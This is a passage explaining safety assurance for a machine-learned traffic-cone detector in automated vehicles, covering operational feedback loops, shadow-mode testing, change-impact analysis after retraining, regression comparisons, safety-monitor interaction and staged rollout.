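In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd place these responses in a process with two loops. In the inner loop, which covers development, the team collects data, trains and evaluates the model, analyses the causes of its weaknesses, and improves it, repeating these steps until there is enough evidence for a safety argument. The team then assesses its confidence in that argument and may repeat the loop if there is any deficit. The system goes into service only after the team has confirmed its confidence.

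The outer loop starts when operation provides new knowledge. If observations reduce uncertainty, the developer can consider a wider domain. Observations may also increase uncertainty by revealing an unknown triggering condition or contradicting an assumption. Burton and Herd say the developer may then have to restrict the system or remove it from service until a new argument accounts for the discovery.

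Suppose the monthly survey finds yellow cones in one region. The manufacturer switches the function off there, an outer-loop change that doesn't require a new network. It then starts the inner loop by collecting images of yellow cones and testing the current detector on them. If the detector already finds 97% of them, the team may only have to revise the argument and the description of the operating domain. If it finds 60%, the team has to retrain it. The restriction stays in place meanwhile, so the manufacturer doesn't have to rush out an untested update.

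Widening the domain to include night is harder, because the function is switched off then and produces no evidence. More good daytime results would not help. The manufacturer could run the detector at night in *shadow mode*, in which it processes images but has no influence on the car, and have people label a sample of the recordings to estimate how many cones it misses. The wider domain would still need trials with drivers, because shadow mode can't show how they would behave if they relied on the function.

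### What a retrained model reopens

A developer who retrains the network has to find out how much of the old safety case still holds. According to Cârlan et al., both ISO 26262 and UL 4600 require developers to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case. The analysis is difficult for a learned component because a small change in the training data can affect the model unpredictably. *Transfer Assurance* reports that current practice would therefore require a full assessment and a new safety case for every retrained model, and argues that the effort should instead be proportional to the size of the change.

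For the cone detector retrained on yellow cones, the three assertions are affected in different ways.

| Assertion | What the team may be able to keep | What it has to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| ACP-C: The operating domain fits the roadworks | The survey, because it describes roads and not the network | The new description, including which shades of yellow it covers |
| ACP-S: The test report is good evidence of performance | Sound images and labels that the team did not use for retraining | All results, because the old report describes a different network |
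| ACP-I: G2 to G6 are enough to establish G1 | Braking calculations and the analysis of what a missed cone can cause | The causes of failure, and whether the tracker and monitor still compensate for misses |

When a new network replaces an old one, most of the operating data about the old network's behaviour becomes out of date, but the data about the world may remain useful. For example, photographs from the old fleet still show what construction sites look like, but 10,000 clean frames from the old version don't show that the new version works.

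Software can help find the parts of a safety argument that a change affects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) attach tags to the argument and express each piece of evidence as a measured quantity or a logical formula. A query then highlights evidence that a change has made invalid. Their example is the emergency braking of an automated vehicle in a factory. If the cone detector's evidence carried tags for cone colour, a query for "yellow" could find every test and requirement that had assumed red or orange, but it would miss an untagged labelling instruction.

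In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) trace how a change in the inputs affects items such as datasets and performance requirements. Their tool, which they demonstrate on a pedestrian detector, recommends how to address each effect. If yellow cones were added to the inputs, such an analysis would identify effects on the training images, the test images and the recall requirement. Herd and colleagues consider recalculating confidence a useful complement because it shows how much the changes matter to the overall claim.

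The team should compare the new version with the old one cone by cone, because a better overall score isn't enough to accept it. Suppose the new version finds 56 of the cones that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one found. The total found rises from 2,334 to 2,350, and recall from 95.7% to 96.3%. But if a dozen of the 40 stand in one row, the update has introduced a dangerous failure. The team also needs some test images that played no part in the retraining, because a test set loses its value if the team keeps correcting the network until it passes.

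The safeguards around the network need testing again too. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied vehicles in which a safety monitor takes emergency action when the main controller goes wrong. They found that further training could make the controller's behaviour safer but the vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective. Suppose the old cone detector loses the row at 100 of 10,000 sites and a monitor catches 90 of these failures, leaving 10 dangerous sites. The new detector loses the row at only 50 sites, but these are stranger cases and the monitor catches only 35, leaving 15 dangerous sites.

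The manufacturer can limit the harm from such surprises by releasing the new version to a few cars first. If 100 cars each pass one new construction site a day, they cover 3,000 sites in 30 days. If no car loses a whole row, and the sites are independent and typical, the manufacturer can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 sites with 95% confidence. It would need 1,000 cars to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 in the same time, and any undiscovered fault would then already be in use on many roads.
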